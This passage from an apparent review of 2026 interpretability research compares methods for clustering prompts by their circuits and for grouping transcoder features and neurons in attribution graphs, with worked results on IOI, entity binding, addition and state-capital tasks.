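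In an attribution graph, the effect of a triad depends on the sign and size of its edges and on what its features represent. A triad census counts feedforward loops as the same pattern even when their effects differ. If all three edges of a loop are positive, the direct edge from the first node to the last adds to the evidence that arrives through the middle node. If only the direct edge is negative, it works against that evidence and can suppress the answer.

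## Clustering prompts by their circuits

Merging graphs only makes sense among prompts that the model handles by the same mechanism, but researchers don't know in advance which prompts those are. Two studies from 2026 therefore group prompts by the similarity of their per-prompt circuits, then check whether the groups differ in a way that matters.

### One circuit for two tasks

Prompts need to be sorted because a faithfulness score can't always show that a set is mixed. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that a mixed set can produce a faithful circuit. They mixed pairs of tasks drawn from IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion, and looked for a single circuit for each pair. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and then completes "Box D contains the".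 In sequence completion, it continues a repeating series of names.

Their circuits consist of edges between components. They scored the edges with EAP-IG, averaged the scores over 600 prompts, and kept the top 5%. Their faithfulness score has the same form as that of Hanna and colleagues. It exceeds 1 if the circuit does better than the whole model, and falls below 0 if it does worse than the fully corrupted baseline. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores on new prompts were as follows:

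| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. A researcher who had labelled the mixture as one task would see a faithful circuit and have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

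Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. So the mixed circuit mostly combines parts of the other two, with little sign of a third mechanism that handles both tasks.

These shares also help explain how two mechanisms fit into a circuit of fixed size. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it still scores 0.92 on addition. Either the missing edges were unnecessary, or edges chosen for entity binding could replace them. A size limit of 5% seems to leave a lot of spare room, and a tighter one might have produced a circuit that favoured one task.

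Rai and colleagues ran the EAP-IG experiment on ten combinations of model and task pair. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. When single-task circuits were tested on the other task, 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30. Mixing sometimes lowered scores. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the score on sequence completion was 0.62 with the task's own circuit and 0.46 with a circuit found on a mixture with IOI. Uneven mixtures could also work. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a mixture with only 30% IOI prompts reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's score.

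The effect depends partly on the attribution method. Plain EAP reproduced the mixing effect in seven of nine pairs, but the circuit it found on addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively covered only one task. Another test, on IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small, ablated edges directly instead of estimating the effects from gradients. The mixed circuit again worked on both tasks, with scores of 0.84 and 0.46.

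### Transfer between versions of one task

The practical worry is that even a single task, as people define it, may mix prompts that use different circuits. Rai and colleagues investigated this with 32 variants of their four tasks. Some variants change the difficulty, such as IOI with three people instead of two. Others change the syntax, for example by using active or passive sentences, or by changing where the queried item appears in an eight-item list. The rest change the vocabulary, for example by replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y".

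They found a circuit for each variant, then tested it on other variants that differ in only one respect. The shortfall of a circuit $C_i$, found on variant $i$, when it is tested on variant $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on test prompts $D$. In words, it is how much worse the borrowed circuit does than the variant's own. A transfer counts as a failure if the shortfall exceeds the noise floors of both variants. To estimate a noise floor, the researchers resampled the test prompts many times and measured how much the score of an unchanged circuit varied. The median floor was 0.056.

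Over the three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants to test in both directions:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues take the failures as evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. About three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task. Every circuit transferred in sequence completion, so changing the prompt doesn't always cause a failure.

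The best evidence comes from the seven pairs that failed in both directions. Three are the switch from names to letters in IOI, one in each of the three models. A fourth, in Llama, pairs IOI with three people with IOI with an extra filler sentence. The other three are in entity binding, between questions about the last of eight items and questions about an earlier one (the first in Llama, and the third and fourth in Qwen).

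Even these seven vary in strength. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The letters circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Those are real gaps, but in Qwen, the circuit for the eighth item scored 0.96 on questions about the third. This counts as a failure only because the third item's own circuit scored 1.08, which is better than the whole model. It seems odd to say that a circuit doesn't explain the model's behaviour when it recovers 96% of it.

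Comparing edges would not have produced the same classification. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. For comparison, two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of 0.58.

### What one-way transfer can mean

One-way transfer was by far the most common outcome. In Qwen, for example, the circuit for questions about the first item scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth item's own circuit scored 0.93. The circuit for the eighth item scored 1.22 on questions about the first, compared with 0.80 for the first item's own circuit.

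Rai and colleagues suggest two explanations. One variant's mechanism may include the other's, for example if the model uses one set of edges for easy prompts and adds more edges for hard ones. Or the two variants may have different mechanisms that partly overlap. The second is plausible for entity binding, where earlier work they cite found three interacting mechanisms.

The mixing experiment suggests that one-way transfer can also occur when one variant triggers two mechanisms and the other triggers only one of them. The circuit found on addition and entity binding together transferred to pure addition, but the addition circuit would fail on the half of the mixture that is about boxes. In such cases, we should be suspicious of the circuit that transfers, because it may combine both mechanisms.

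A more mundane explanation is that some circuits are just bad. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of three items scored 0.41 on its own test prompts and did about as well on lists of four to eight items, scoring between 0.40 and 0.47. But the rule compares those scores with the scores of the longer lists' own circuits, which were between 0.73 and 1.06. It therefore classifies all six pairs that involve the three-item list as one-way, although the scores suggest that the three-item circuit is equally poor everywhere.

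Other one-way results come from very small differences. On addition, no circuit lost more than about 0.03 on any other variant, and every circuit scored at least 0.90 wherever it was tested. Two of the five pairs still count as one-way because the noise floors for addition were only 0.013 to 0.031. These floors also cover only variation from the choice of test prompts. A second circuit found on fresh prompts from the same variant would have scored somewhat differently too, and that variation could easily explain a shortfall of 0.03.

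Two-way transfer doesn't prove a single mechanism either. The mixing experiment suggests that the circuits have room for extra edges, so both may contain the edges for two mechanisms.

### Sorting prompts by their attribution scores

To separate the mechanisms before they are averaged together, Rai and colleagues add a grouping step to the usual procedure, which they call data-driven circuit discovery. The grouping could be done in many ways. Their version, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

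1. Compute the EAP-IG score of every edge on every prompt, without averaging over prompts. Each prompt then has an attribution vector with one number per edge, which means tens of thousands of numbers for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama.

2. Turn each vector into zeros and ones. The edges with the largest absolute scores get a one, down to the point where they hold 99% of the prompt's total, and all the others get a zero. If a prompt had four edges with scores of 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5, the first three would get a one.

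3. Reduce each vector to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts differ most and records each prompt's position on them.

4. Divide the prompts into $K$ clusters with k-means. This algorithm alternates between assigning each prompt to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its prompts.

5. Run ordinary EAP-IG on each cluster separately, which gives one circuit per cluster.

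The second step discards the sign and size of the scores, so two prompts look alike if they rely on the same edges, even if those edges contribute different amounts. The researchers report similar results without this step.

The researchers also had to choose the number of clusters, $K$. For mixtures of tasks, they used the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in random data without clusters. They then picked the smallest $K$ at which adding another cluster brought no clear improvement.

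As a control, they randomly divided the same prompts into the same number of groups, of the same sizes, and found a circuit for each group. Circuits for separate groups will differ somewhat even when the grouping is random, and the control shows by how much.

On mixtures of tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from a single task. In GPT-2 small, the algorithm made three clusters of sequence completion and four of IOI. The sequence-completion circuits were highly faithful on sequence completion and scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the reverse held for the IOI circuits. The random groups each contained both tasks, and their circuits worked on both, as the mixing experiment would predict. Within IOI, two of the four clusters consisted of prompts with letter labels, but only one of the two circuits was at its most faithful on such prompts.

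Within a single task, the gap statistic produced too many clusters, with a median of 10 for sets that contained only two or three variants. The researchers therefore set $K$ to the number of variants they had written, without giving the algorithm the variant label of each prompt. But someone looking for unknown mechanisms within a task won't know how many there are, and Rai and colleagues describe the automatic choice of $K$ as an open problem.

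With $K$ set this way, the clusters separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transfers. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The circuits separated the variants less clearly. In four of the seven pairs, different cluster circuits covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed this pattern more weakly. The random groups showed a boundary between variants in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the cluster circuits weren't consistently more structured than the random ones. The method is therefore clearly informative only for the largest differences, which a researcher would also find by testing the variants against each other. The authors treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms.

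### Tracing why attention heads attend

Rai and colleagues' circuits show which components are connected, but not what passes between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) clusters prompts using more specific information. Its method, ACC++, traces which parts of the residual stream made an attention head attend where it did. Attribution graphs leave this out because they freeze the attention patterns.

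A head's attention score between the current position $d$ and an earlier position $s$ depends on the residual stream at both positions and on a fixed matrix $\Omega$, which combines the head's query and key weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. The score is then a sum over these pairs:

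$$A'_{ds} = \sum_k (x^d \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x^s)$$

The head gives a high score when the current position has a lot of $u_k$ and the earlier position has a lot of $v_k$. Since the residual stream is itself a sum of the outputs of earlier components, each term divides further. If component $m$ wrote the vector $o_m$ at the current position, its contribution through pair $k$ is

$$(o_m \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x^s)$$

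The paper defines a signal as one component's output along one of these directions. Every head has many candidate signals. ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank them by their effect on the head's final attention weight on a position, which also depends on the other positions' attention scores. It then removes candidates from the top of the list until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend to that position. ACC++ handles signals at the earlier positions in the same way.

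ACC++ traces a whole circuit backward, starting from the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer. It finds the signals behind their attention, moves to the components that sent those signals, and repeats until nothing is left to trace. This takes only one run of the model and requires no corrupted prompts or transcoders. For IOI in GPT-2 small, an average circuit has 85 nodes and 154 edges. When the trace reaches an MLP block, ACC++ records that the block supplied a signal but not what caused it to do so, whereas attribution graphs can trace through MLPs.

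A language model writes a short description of each signal from the texts where it is strongest. The signal counts as interpretable if a judge model accepts the description more often for those texts than for random ones. 63% of the IOI signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M (a small research model) and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This is a fairly low bar, because the test only rules out descriptions that fit random text equally well.

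Franco and colleagues then traced a circuit for each IOI prompt that the model answered correctly. The prompts used 15 wordings, with the two names in either order. The correct answer comes first in the order called ABBA ("Mary and John", where John is the giver) and second in BABA. The researchers treated each circuit as a set of edges labelled with their signal directions and measured the Jaccard distance between each pair of circuits. They clustered the circuits by repeatedly joining the two groups with the smallest average distance between them.

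GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, with no clear subdivision by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording. The two models are about the same size and performed the same task, so we can't predict how a model's circuits will divide from the task alone. The researchers report that circuits also vary with prompt format in Gemma-2 2B.

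In GPT-2 small, a representative circuit from one cluster shared many signals with a representative circuit from the other. The main exception was at head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name to the output and is a known part of the IOI circuit. The signals that guide this head's attention pointed in partly opposite directions in the two clusters.

In the BABA example, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the matching signal at the final "to", which causes head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". In ABBA prompts, the right name comes first in the pair, so this signal can't pick it out, and head 9.9 uses vaguer cues about words in parallel structures. The researchers conclude that head 9.9 does the same job in both cases but finds the name by different means.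 They call this account suggestive because it is based on descriptions written by a language model.

They also translated IOI into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits divided first by name order, then by language within each order. The same components were active across languages, but many of the signals between them were specific to one language. Spanish and Portuguese prompts mixed more than the others did. Across the six pairs of languages, the average distance between circuits correlated with published measures of how much the languages differ in syntax (0.83) and ancestry (0.88). The correlations were similar in Gemma-2 2B (0.80 and 0.84).

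These correlations are high, but they come from only six pairs of four languages. English is the only non-Romance language and is in half of the pairs, so a simple difference between English and the other three could produce most of the correlation.

### Families of tasks

The same idea applies to tasks as well as prompts. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared twelve tasks in GPT-2 small to find which components serve all of them, which serve a group of related tasks, and which serve only one. The components are the model's 144 attention heads and the two weight matrices of each MLP block.

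They first reduce the effect of wording. Each task has 100 prompts, each written in five paraphrases. For every paraphrase, they compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. They average the gradients over the five paraphrases, so that effects specific to one phrasing tend to cancel. Then they apply singular value decomposition to the averaged gradients of each layer's heads, and separately to those of its MLP, and keep the few directions that account for 95% of the variation. A unit scores high if it has a large share in these directions and the gradients in its part of the layer (heads or MLP) point consistently the same way.

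This method ranked heads for a single task about as well as EAP-IG did, without using any corrupted prompts. On IOI, its top ten heads all belong to the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers found by hand.

To compare two tasks $s$ and $t$, the method takes the directions $U_u^s$ and $U_u^t$ that belong to a unit $u$ and measures how far they coincide:

$$\text{overlap}(u, s, t) = \frac{\lVert (U_u^s)^T U_u^t \rVert_F^2}{\min(\rho_u^s, \rho_u^t)}$$

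Here $\rho$ is the number of directions for each task, and the overlap is 1 if one set of directions contains the other. The researchers weight the overlap by the unit's importance to both tasks. A unit is universal if its weighted overlap is high across all pairs of tasks, family-shared if the overlap is high mainly within one family of tasks, and task-specific if the unit matters far more to one task than to any other. The remaining units are mixed.

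Zhang and colleagues clustered the twelve tasks into four families (numeric comparison, subject–verb agreement, factual recall and gender), with IOI and the coloured-objects task left over. They then supplied these families to the algorithm that labels the units, so the existence of family-shared units is partly built into the procedure. The same is true of universal units, because the threshold is set at the top tenth of all units, which will always contain some.

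The causal test is more informative. The researchers restricted the residual stream to the directions of a given set of units and measured how much the right answer's lead over a wrong one grew, compared with random sets of the same size. Nine universal units, mostly heads in the first three layers, increased the lead on all twelve tasks. Two heads for numeric comparison increased it on both numeric tasks (by 0.32 and 0.40) and on none of the others. They reduced it by 0.50 on IOI, so their effects aren't limited to numeric tasks.

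Other families were less self-contained. Two heads assigned to subject–verb agreement raised the lead by 0.53 to 0.80 on the three agreement tasks, but by 0.95 on gendered pronouns and 2.20 on a test of gender bias. The family label would make a reader expect larger effects on the agreement tasks. Perhaps all these tasks require the model to identify the subject of the sentence.

The IOI-specific units give better support for the method. Six of the seven heads that Zhang and colleagues describe belong to the known IOI circuit, whereas a random seven would include one or two. Together, the IOI-specific units increased the lead only on IOI.

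The method averages within each task, so it can't distinguish several mechanisms for the same task. If GPT-2 small handles ABBA and BABA prompts differently, the spectral analysis combines both mechanisms into a single description of IOI, as the ordinary procedure does.

### A different mechanism or only different wording

Any change to a prompt changes the model's activations somewhere, so per-prompt circuits will always vary. A clustering algorithm will always find the largest source of variation, which need not be a difference in mechanism. Zhang and colleagues roughly measured how much wording alone contributes by dividing the distance between gradients for paraphrases of one prompt by the distance between the averaged gradients of different prompts. The ratio was 0.13 for one of the agreement tasks, 0.57 for IOI and 0.81 for coloured objects, where rephrasing a question changed the gradients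 nearly as much as asking about something else.

Wording alone could explain the perfect clusters in the mixtures of tasks. Addition problems look nothing like sentences about Mary and John, so clustering by word counts would probably separate them too. Rai and colleagues compare their clusters with random groups but not with clusters based on the text, so their control doesn't rule this out.

Their addition results show more clearly that attribution scores can form clean clusters even when the circuits are nearly interchangeable. In Llama, the clusters separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, and sums written in symbols from sums written in words. Prompts of the form "How much is 20 plus 40?" got a cluster of their own. Yet the circuits for these same variants lost at most 0.03 when exchanged in the transfer test. The attribution method may have picked different but interchangeable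 edges for each variant, as in the copying task of Makou and colleagues.

But the clusters don't follow every change in the text. In both Qwen and Llama, entity-binding prompts with commas and those with full stops fell into the same clusters in equal numbers. In Llama, the position clusters isolated questions about the first and last items but mixed those about the middle ones. The eight position variants share one template and differ only in which item the question is about, so a real difference in how the model finds items at the ends of a list would explain that pattern more easily than vocabulary would.

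Name order in GPT-2 small is probably the best candidate for a difference in mechanism. ABBA and BABA prompts contain the same words, and the clusters of Franco and colleagues showed no clear subdivision across 15 different wordings. Rai and colleagues used a different attribution method and also found that GPT-2 small's IOI prompts divide roughly by name order, while in Qwen and Llama the two orders share a cluster. Two unrelated methods are unlikely to produce the same split by accident.

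Yet the transfer test would partly miss this difference. In GPT-2 small, the BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59. If Franco and colleagues are right, the two orders use many of the same heads but differ in the signals that pass between them. A component circuit keeps all of a head's inputs along the chosen edges, whatever they contain, so it can cover both orders without showing how they differ. A successful transfer between component circuits is therefore weak evidence that two prompts use the same signals between heads.

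Intervening on the signals would be a more direct test. If GPT-2 small uses "second item in a parallel pair" to find the name in BABA prompts, adding that signal to the wrong name should redirect head 9.9 to it, and removing the signal should impair the model more on BABA prompts than on ABBA ones. Varying the wording while holding the supposed mechanism constant would also help, since a cluster that breaks up under paraphrase probably reflected the wording.

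The appropriate number of clusters also depends on what counts as the same mechanism. A Spanish and a French IOI prompt use many of the same components with partly different signals, and a distance based on shared signals grows with every difference. Clustering by attribution graph could easily put the capital-city prompts into one cluster per state, unless the researcher first groups the state features, which merging would also require.

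## Grouping features by how they respond to other prompts

Researchers need a way to tell when features in graphs for different prompts do the same job, such as a "Texas" feature in one graph and a "California" feature in another. Grouping features by hand can take one or two hours per graph. Three papers from 2026 automate this step, grouping features by where they are active on additional prompts, by what activates them and what they promote, or by written descriptions of what they represent.

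### How one role splits into many features

No single feature was active on all twelve of Ameisen and colleagues' "during" prompts, which they give as an example of feature splitting. A transcoder splits a feature when it divides what a person would call one concept among several narrower features. Splitting gets worse as the transcoder's dictionary (the full set of features it has learned) grows. A small dictionary might contain one feature for saying "during", while a large one has room for separate features for wars, meals and school terms. Like the state features on the capitals prompts, each narrow feature could then fall below the threshold of a consensus circuit, even if every prompt activated some feature that promoted "during".

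Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. Someone who looked for the general feature in the graph for a prompt about New York wouldn't find it, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent New York as a US city.

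Smaller dictionaries have more general features but capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues expect a proper solution to need dictionaries with features at several levels of generality. With current dictionaries, researchers have to group the features afterwards.

### Probe prompting

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) start from the attribution graph of one seed prompt, such as the Dallas sentence. They build the graph for Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million features. A language model then picks out the main concepts in the seed and writes four or five probe prompts about them. The probes are similar to the seed in structure but differ in which concepts appear and where. For the Dallas sentence, they include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States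 is Texas".

The researchers run the probes through the model and record where each feature in the graph is active. They summarise the results as a cross-prompt activation signature, a short list of numbers for each feature. It covers how often the feature peaks on the same token, how many different tokens it peaks on, and whether these are function words such as "is" and "the" or words with content. Another entry measures how concentrated the activation is:

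$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{a_{\max} - \bar{a}}{a_{\max}}$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation on a probe and $\bar{a}$ its average over the tokens. A feature that is active on only one token out of ten has a sparsity of 0.9, and one that is equally active on all ten has a sparsity of 0. The signature uses the median over the probes.

One feature in layer 20 shows why the extra prompts help. On the Dallas sentence it peaks on "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. On the probes it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", all followed by the word "capital", so it seems to promote "capital" instead.

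Fixed rules turn each signature into a role. A feature gets the first role in this table whose rule it satisfies:

| Role | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on one token only, on at least 80% of the probes | Active on "iPhone" |
| Say X | Peaks on function words, with much weaker activation elsewhere, in layer 7 or later | Promotes "capital" |
| Relationship | Median sparsity below 0.45 | Active throughout sentences about capitals |
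| Concept | Peaks mostly on content words, or is in one of the earliest layers | Active on "Edward Hopper" and on the title of his painting *Nighthawks* |

Dictionary and concept features are named after the token that activates them most. A say-X feature is named after a nearby content word, usually the next one. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. In the Dallas graph, this groups 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes, including "Texas", "capital" and "Say (Austin)".

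The exact thresholds seem to matter little, since changing any of the main ones by 10% moved at most 1.5% of the features to another role. But standard clustering methods found between 8 and 13 groups in the signatures, so the four roles are a coarse division of them.

Each grouping uses several prompts about the same entity, which affects the names. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas and Oakland graphs and found 29 features that appear in both under different names. Fifteen are "Say (Austin)" in one graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other, and four are "Texas" in one and "California" in the other. They treat these as sensible reassignments. A more natural explanation is that the fifteen features promote capitals in general, and that the Dallas probes couldn't reveal this because Austin was the only capital they mentioned. If so, the two graphs share more than the labels suggest. Birardi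 and Paulo suggest adding near-miss probes in future, and a sentence about Sacramento among the Dallas probes would test this explanation.

The paper also measures how many features recur by identity. For the fifty states, the average Jaccard overlap between two graphs was 0.54 in early layers and 0.29 in late ones, closer to the answer. (The paper describes this as a comparison of different phrasings. But it covers 1,225 pairs, exactly the number of ways to pair up fifty states, so it probably compares different states.)

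### Swapping one entity for another

To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo try to make the model answer as if the prompt were about something else. For example, on a prompt about Fort Wayne, Indiana, they suppress the features grouped under Indiana and activate those grouped under Minnesota based on that state's own graph and probes. If the labels are right, the model should answer "Saint Paul" instead of "Indianapolis". Attention isn't frozen during the test, so the method doesn't guarantee any of the effect.

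Each question has an input (the city), an intermediate step (the state) and an answer (the capital). The researchers swap the features for every combination of the three. The default strength amplifies the target features by a factor of 20. When a swap fails at that strength, they search for one that works. As a control, they use the same number of random features in each layer, chosen from outside the labelled groups.

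They tested four kinds of question, about state capitals, the authors of books in which a character appears, the founders of companies that make a product, and the first names of painters. The preprint counts 44,596 interventions, while the conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives 45,596. The table shows the share of pairs for which the model gave the target's answer:

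| Domain | Pairs | All three fields, default strength | Best combination for the domain, default strength | Best combination and strength for each pair | Random features, best of three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2,450 | 31.4% | 43.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

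The paper's headline figure for states is 72.8%, but a pair counts as a success if any combination worked at any strength the researchers tried. With one combination for all states, the rate is 43.6%, which is a better measure of how well the labels predict the outcome of a new swap. The random sets got fewer attempts, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. The control figures for states are also inconsistent, because single random sets at the default strength succeeded on 4.6% of swaps and the best of three sets can't do worse than that. With either control figure, the labelled features would still succeed far more often than the random sets.

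Another set of tests supports the grouping more directly. For the Dallas graph, a person had already sorted 22 features into five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect the other 49 states to Austin and succeeded for 40 with their own groups, 38 with the human groups, and none when they shuffled the labels on the human groups. Activating the graph's 200 most influential features as a single block worked for only one state. In an earlier run, they had sorted these 200 features by the pipeline's labels and tried the same combinations of fields, with a success rate of 82%. So it matters a lot which features a swap leaves out, and the labels help to choose them. The human groups used far fewer features, though, with about 4 amplified per swap, compared with 97 for the automatic groups.

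Making the original answer disappear is much weaker evidence, because almost any large disturbance will stop the model from outputting "Indianapolis". Random features removed the original answer in 83% of the state swaps, compared with 93% for the labelled features. In the other three domains, random features removed it more often than the labelled ones.

The failures show several ways in which a label can be wrong:

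- Some groups are broader than their names. A swap from Vermont to Kansas produced Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. The "Kansas" features seem to represent Kansas and its cities without singling out the capital.
- Some names describe the wrong thing. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the "company" features made the model say "Rift", the name of the product, when it should have named the founder, Palmer Luckey.
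- Input features interfere with the answer. Adding the character's features to those for the book and the author lowered the success rate on books from 66.7% to 6.7%.
- The rules depend on English. On a French prompt, the groups became incoherent until the researchers added French function words to the list.

Each state's groups come from its own prompts, and a swap tests them on another state's prompt. The test therefore goes beyond the prompts that produced the groups, but only the city in the sentence changes. Birardi and Paulo developed the method on state capitals and applied it unchanged to the other domains. Its success on books suggests that the rules aren't specific to geography. However, all four domains consist of two-step factual questions with fixed wording.

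### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

Probe prompting considers only where a feature is active. *ADAG* also considers how it affects the output, and it groups neurons over a whole dataset of prompts at once. For each neuron in a prompt's circuit, it computes an attribution profile, which consists of two vectors:

$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = f\, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial f}$$

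Here $f$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token in the prompt, and $y_j$ is the logit of the $j$-th candidate answer. The input vector divides the neuron's activation among the words that caused it, and the output vector gives the neuron's effect on each of the five most likely answers. A neuron often depends on words far from its own position. After the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to explain a typical neuron's activation.

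To compare two neurons on a prompt, *ADAG* takes the cosine similarity $a$ of their input vectors and $c$ of their output vectors, sets negative values to zero, and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

If $a$ = 0.9 and $c$ = 0.1, then $s$ is 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.5. Two neurons therefore count as similar only if they have both similar causes and similar effects. A neuron that promotes "Austin" won't be grouped with one that suppresses it, even if "Dallas" activates both. *ADAG* averages $s$ over the prompts whose circuits contain both neurons, then uses spectral clustering to find sets of neurons that are more similar to each other than to the rest.

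For the capitals dataset, which contains questions about cities in different US states, the researchers chose 64 clusters. Almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had opposite effects on every candidate answer, compared with 10–23% of pairs under standard clustering of the same profiles. A language model then described each cluster.

Setting a cluster's neurons to zero shows whether its description is plausible. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of about 96% as the answer to the Dallas question. Zeroing the "capital city first token" cluster made "Texas" the top answer, at 93%. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered "Austin" to 53% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22%. Zeroing most other clusters had little effect.

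The capital cluster had a similar effect on the two other prompts in the paper. On one, it changed the answer from "Sacramento" to "California". On the Georgia prompt, where Llama already preferred "Georgia" to "Atlanta", it raised the probability of "Georgia" from about 63% to 97%. The clusters for individual states were less consistent. Ablating the "Los Angeles California" cluster only lowered the probability of "Sacramento" from about 94% to 89%. All three prompts belong to the dataset that produced the clusters, so these results don't test the clusters on new prompts.

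*ADAG* gives two neurons a similarity of zero if they never appear in the same prompt's circuit. A neuron for Texas and one for California will rarely appear together, so the method is unlikely to group them, even if they play the same role on their own prompts. This is probably why so many of the 64 clusters are specific to one state. *ADAG* can group redundant neurons that play the same role on the same prompts, but a person still has to recognise that the Texas and California clusters correspond.

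A cluster can also respond in a clear pattern across prompts without being necessary on any one of them. The researchers traced Llama on 10,000 addition problems and made 256 clusters, including one that is active mainly when the sum is near 40 or 140. For 18 + 24, setting any single cluster to zero or doubling it did not change the top answer. Llama may combine so many partial methods for addition that it doesn't need any particular one.

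*ADAG* gives better evidence of an effect across wordings. It tests about 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give harmful medical advice. One of the 20 clusters responds to the word "pills" and seems to steer the model toward a safe answer. Across the variants, the cluster's attribution correlated at −0.70 with the rate of harmful answers. Setting the cluster to zero on the original prompt raised that rate from 28% to 88%, though it also made more of the answers incoherent. Here too, the correlation was measured on the same variants used to form the clusters.

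### Letting a language model sort the features

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) try a simpler approach that groups features without additional prompts. GPT-5 mini writes a description of each feature in a graph of Gemma-2-2B, based on five texts that strongly activate the feature and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. GPT-5 mini then sorts the descriptions into supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features. It assigns the rest in batches, then merges or removes groups. A small graph costs about five cents to annotate and a dense one about 60 cents.

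The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. They gave a language model the description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, and asked it which feature belonged in the supernode. It chose correctly 81% of the time for the automatic groups (made from the 50 most influential features) and 67% for the human ones, with chance at 10%. This comparison favours the automatic method, which formed its groups from such descriptions. A person may group features with dissimilar descriptions because they play the same role in the circuit, which would lower the score.

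Patel and colleagues also tested the pipeline on 100 two-step capitals questions, half about US states and half about countries. It produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features that the pipeline didn't group, and in the third, the graph contained no suitable features. Setting the features in these supernodes to zero generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely, including on questions that Gemma had got wrong.

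The pipeline groups the features of one graph at a time, and the steering test uses the same prompts as the graphs. The pipeline also gives GPT-5 mini the original prompt and the model's three most likely answers to use while sorting. GPT-5 mini's training data surely included the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so it can predict the intermediate step. The steering results show that the features in these groups affect the answer. But 99 of the 100 graphs contained features for the intermediate step, so the test provides very little evidence about whether the pipeline would still produce a group for that step when the model had answered without it.

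On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier work had found. The pipeline doesn't use features' connections, layers or positions. Descriptions alone may be enough to recognise "Texas", but not to distinguish features with different roles in adding two numbers.

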